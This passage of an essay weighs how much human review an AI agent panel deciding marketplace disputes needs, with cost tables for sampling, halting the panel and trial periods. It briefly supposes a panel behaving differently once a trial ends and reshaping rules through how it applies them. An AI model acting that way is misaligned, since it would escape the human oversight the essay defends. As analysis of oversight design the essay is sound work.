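Some legal scholars think people have no general claim to a human decision-maker. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Volokh argues for evaluating an AI judge by its work. He thinks people should in principle accept an AI judge if its opinions regularly won writing competitions against human judges and it was secure against hacking. A panel of humans would compare the opinions (Axios, *Can judging be automated?*, 2018).

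Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that predicting a good judge's ruling from patterns in legal texts would not make an AI system a desirable judge. Volokh could reply that a losing party can examine the reasons in an opinion however a machine produced them. A more practical problem is that a persuasive opinion may rest on a misread delivery log. Competitions also compare opinions one at a time, so they would not show whether a single model repeats the same mistake in thousands of cases. Even under Volokh's test, humans decide whether the machine qualifies.

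The law professor Aziz Huq also rejects a general right to a human decision, and would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Cary Coglianese writes in the Yale Journal on Regulation that Huq finds no intrinsic moral objection to government automation and would limit it on technical and practical grounds. Solove and Matsumi (2024) disagree about the moral question, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle, although they accept that humans often review algorithms badly.

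Huq warns in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* that individual appeals can increase errors. Suppose an algorithm correctly gives some students low grades, and mostly wealthy parents complain. If human reviewers wrongly raise those grades, the appeals add mistakes. Huq therefore wants review to focus on the tool's overall performance. In the marketplace, large companies might similarly appeal more often and more skilfully than small sellers. But someone still has to measure the panel's performance and order changes, so Huq's proposal moves human authority from individual rulings to the system as a whole.

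### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the panel errs in 2% of rulings. A review takes five minutes of a supervisor's time at $60 an hour, so it costs $5. Supervisors correct half of the errors they review, but they also overturn 0.5% of the correct rulings. Both kinds of mistake cost the amount at stake in the dispute.

Among 10,000 rulings, 200 are wrong and supervisors correct 100 of them. They also spoil 49 of the 9,800 correct ones, so review removes a net 51 errors. Reviewing all 10,000 costs $50,000, or about $980 for each error removed. A review therefore pays for itself only when more than about $980 is at stake. In general, it pays when

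S × [e × k − (1 − e) × w] > c

Here S is the amount at stake, e is the panel's error rate, k is the share of errors that supervisors correct, w is the share of correct rulings they wrongly overturn, and c is the cost of a review. Throughout the table, k is one half and c is $5.

| Panel's error rate | Supervisors overturn 0.25% of correct rulings | 0.5% | 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pays above about $220 | $250 | $340 |
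| 2% | Pays above about $660 | $980 | Never pays |
| 1% | Pays above about $1,980 | $100,000 | Never pays |

When the panel's error rate is 2%, supervisors who wrongly overturn more than about 1% of correct rulings add more errors than they remove, so review would not be worthwhile even if their time were free. Review may also stop being worth its cost when the panel improves. If the panel's error rate fell from 2% to 1% and the supervisors stayed the same, the break-even stake would rise from $980 to $100,000.

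The supervisors' attention matters just as much. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with the dangerous command, they would correct 27 of every 10,000 rulings and wrongly reverse 49. The marketplace therefore has to measure wrongful reversals as well as missed errors. Along with the planted errors, it could include correct rulings that look suspicious and count how many of them the supervisors overturn.

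The two kinds of mistake may not cost the same. A seller the panel wrongly expels may lose a business, while a supervisor who wrongly readmits a seller may expose a few buyers to bad service. If the first mistake costs $2,000 and the second $500, reviewing an expulsion is worth about $17.50 at the original error rates, well above the $5 it costs.

### What the accuracy test leaves out

The calculation gives no value to a fair hearing. Under it, a seller in a $200 dispute would never reach a human, however unjust the ruling seemed. With $400 at stake, a review costs $5 and prevents about $2 of losses on average, so the marketplace would be paying about $3 per dispute for a human hearing. It could reduce the total by reviewing only the cases where someone requests a review.

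The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing more than other people does not give an expert the right to rule them. If he is correct, a panel of agents that outperforms every human supervisor still needs some other source of authority, such as the consent of people who can withdraw it. But legitimacy can justify only so much bad human review. A seller gains little from a human hearing if the reviewer is more likely to overturn a correct ruling than to correct a wrong one.

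The calculation also treats errors as independent. The same 2% average could arise if the panel made no mistakes for 49 days and then, after a faulty update, got all 10,000 rulings wrong on the fiftieth. At $400 per error, that day's errors would cost $4 million. Human judges also make mistakes, but a thousand of them are unlikely to all make the same one on the same day.

Being able to halt the panel is worth far more against shared errors than correcting rulings one by one. Suppose supervisors review a random 1% of rulings, which costs $500 a day, and halt the panel after they overturn three in one day. On the bad day, about 600 wrong rulings would take effect before the halt, costing $240,000 instead of $4 million. Mistaken reversals would halt the panel needlessly on about five days a year. The saving would disappear if supervisors shared the panel's misunderstanding, because they would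 not recognise the fault.

### Keeping authority over less

The marketplace can keep control without reviewing every dispute. The table compares some options, assuming that a review costs $5 and that 3% of disputes involve more than $980.

| What humans decide | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every ruling | $350,000 a week | Needs about 139 supervisors, who may spoil correct rulings |
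| Rules only | $12,000 a week | The panel can change what a rule means by how it applies it |
| Grave cases only | $10,500 a week | Many small errors can add up to a large harm |
| Every ruling during a 90-day trial, then none | $4.5 million once | A rare fault may not appear until later |

*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) describes a version of the rules-only position. In its hypothetical democracy, human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies them. People can also ask it for advisory opinions in advance. This arrangement keeps public choices with humans and makes rulings more predictable. But wherever a law left a term such as "reasonable delay" undefined, the model would in effect make the rule, as the panel could with late deliveries.

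Human authority over grave cases works like a list of reserved matters and uses similar criteria. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, would base banks' reviews on value at risk, reversibility, customer impact and uncertainty. He also wants evidence that each checkpoint catches problems or changes decisions, though he accepts that some may be necessary for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

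Green also considers how much discretion a decision needs, which the amount of money at stake does not measure. He would leave a decision mainly to an algorithm only if the algorithm has proved trustworthy and the decision follows clear rules. The panel could therefore calculate a late-delivery refund, but a human would decide whether illness excuses the delay, even if only $100 is at stake.

Authority over rules and authority over grave cases work better together than either does alone. Adding the random 1% sample, at $3,500 a week, would let supervisors see how the panel applies the rules in small cases. All three would cost about $26,000 a week, or 7% of the cost of reviewing everything. They would take about 430 of the twenty supervisors' 840 weekly hours, leaving the rest for appeals and rehearsals.

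The argument that agents' aims cannot yet be verified supports a trial period, during which supervisors could watch the panel closely until they trust it. But a trial is more likely to reveal common errors than rare ones. If a panel-wide fault has a 2% chance of appearing each day, a 30-day trial has a 55% chance of missing it and a 90-day trial has a 16% chance. The panel might also behave differently after the trial, or change when its developer updates the model.

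Rost's hypothetical superintelligence would therefore need periodic reauthorisation. An agent panel whose mandate ends unless humans renew it remains under their final authority, even if they rarely review its rulings. If humans give up the power to renew or refuse, they may not be able to take it back once businesses depend on the panel and the people who could replace it have found other work.
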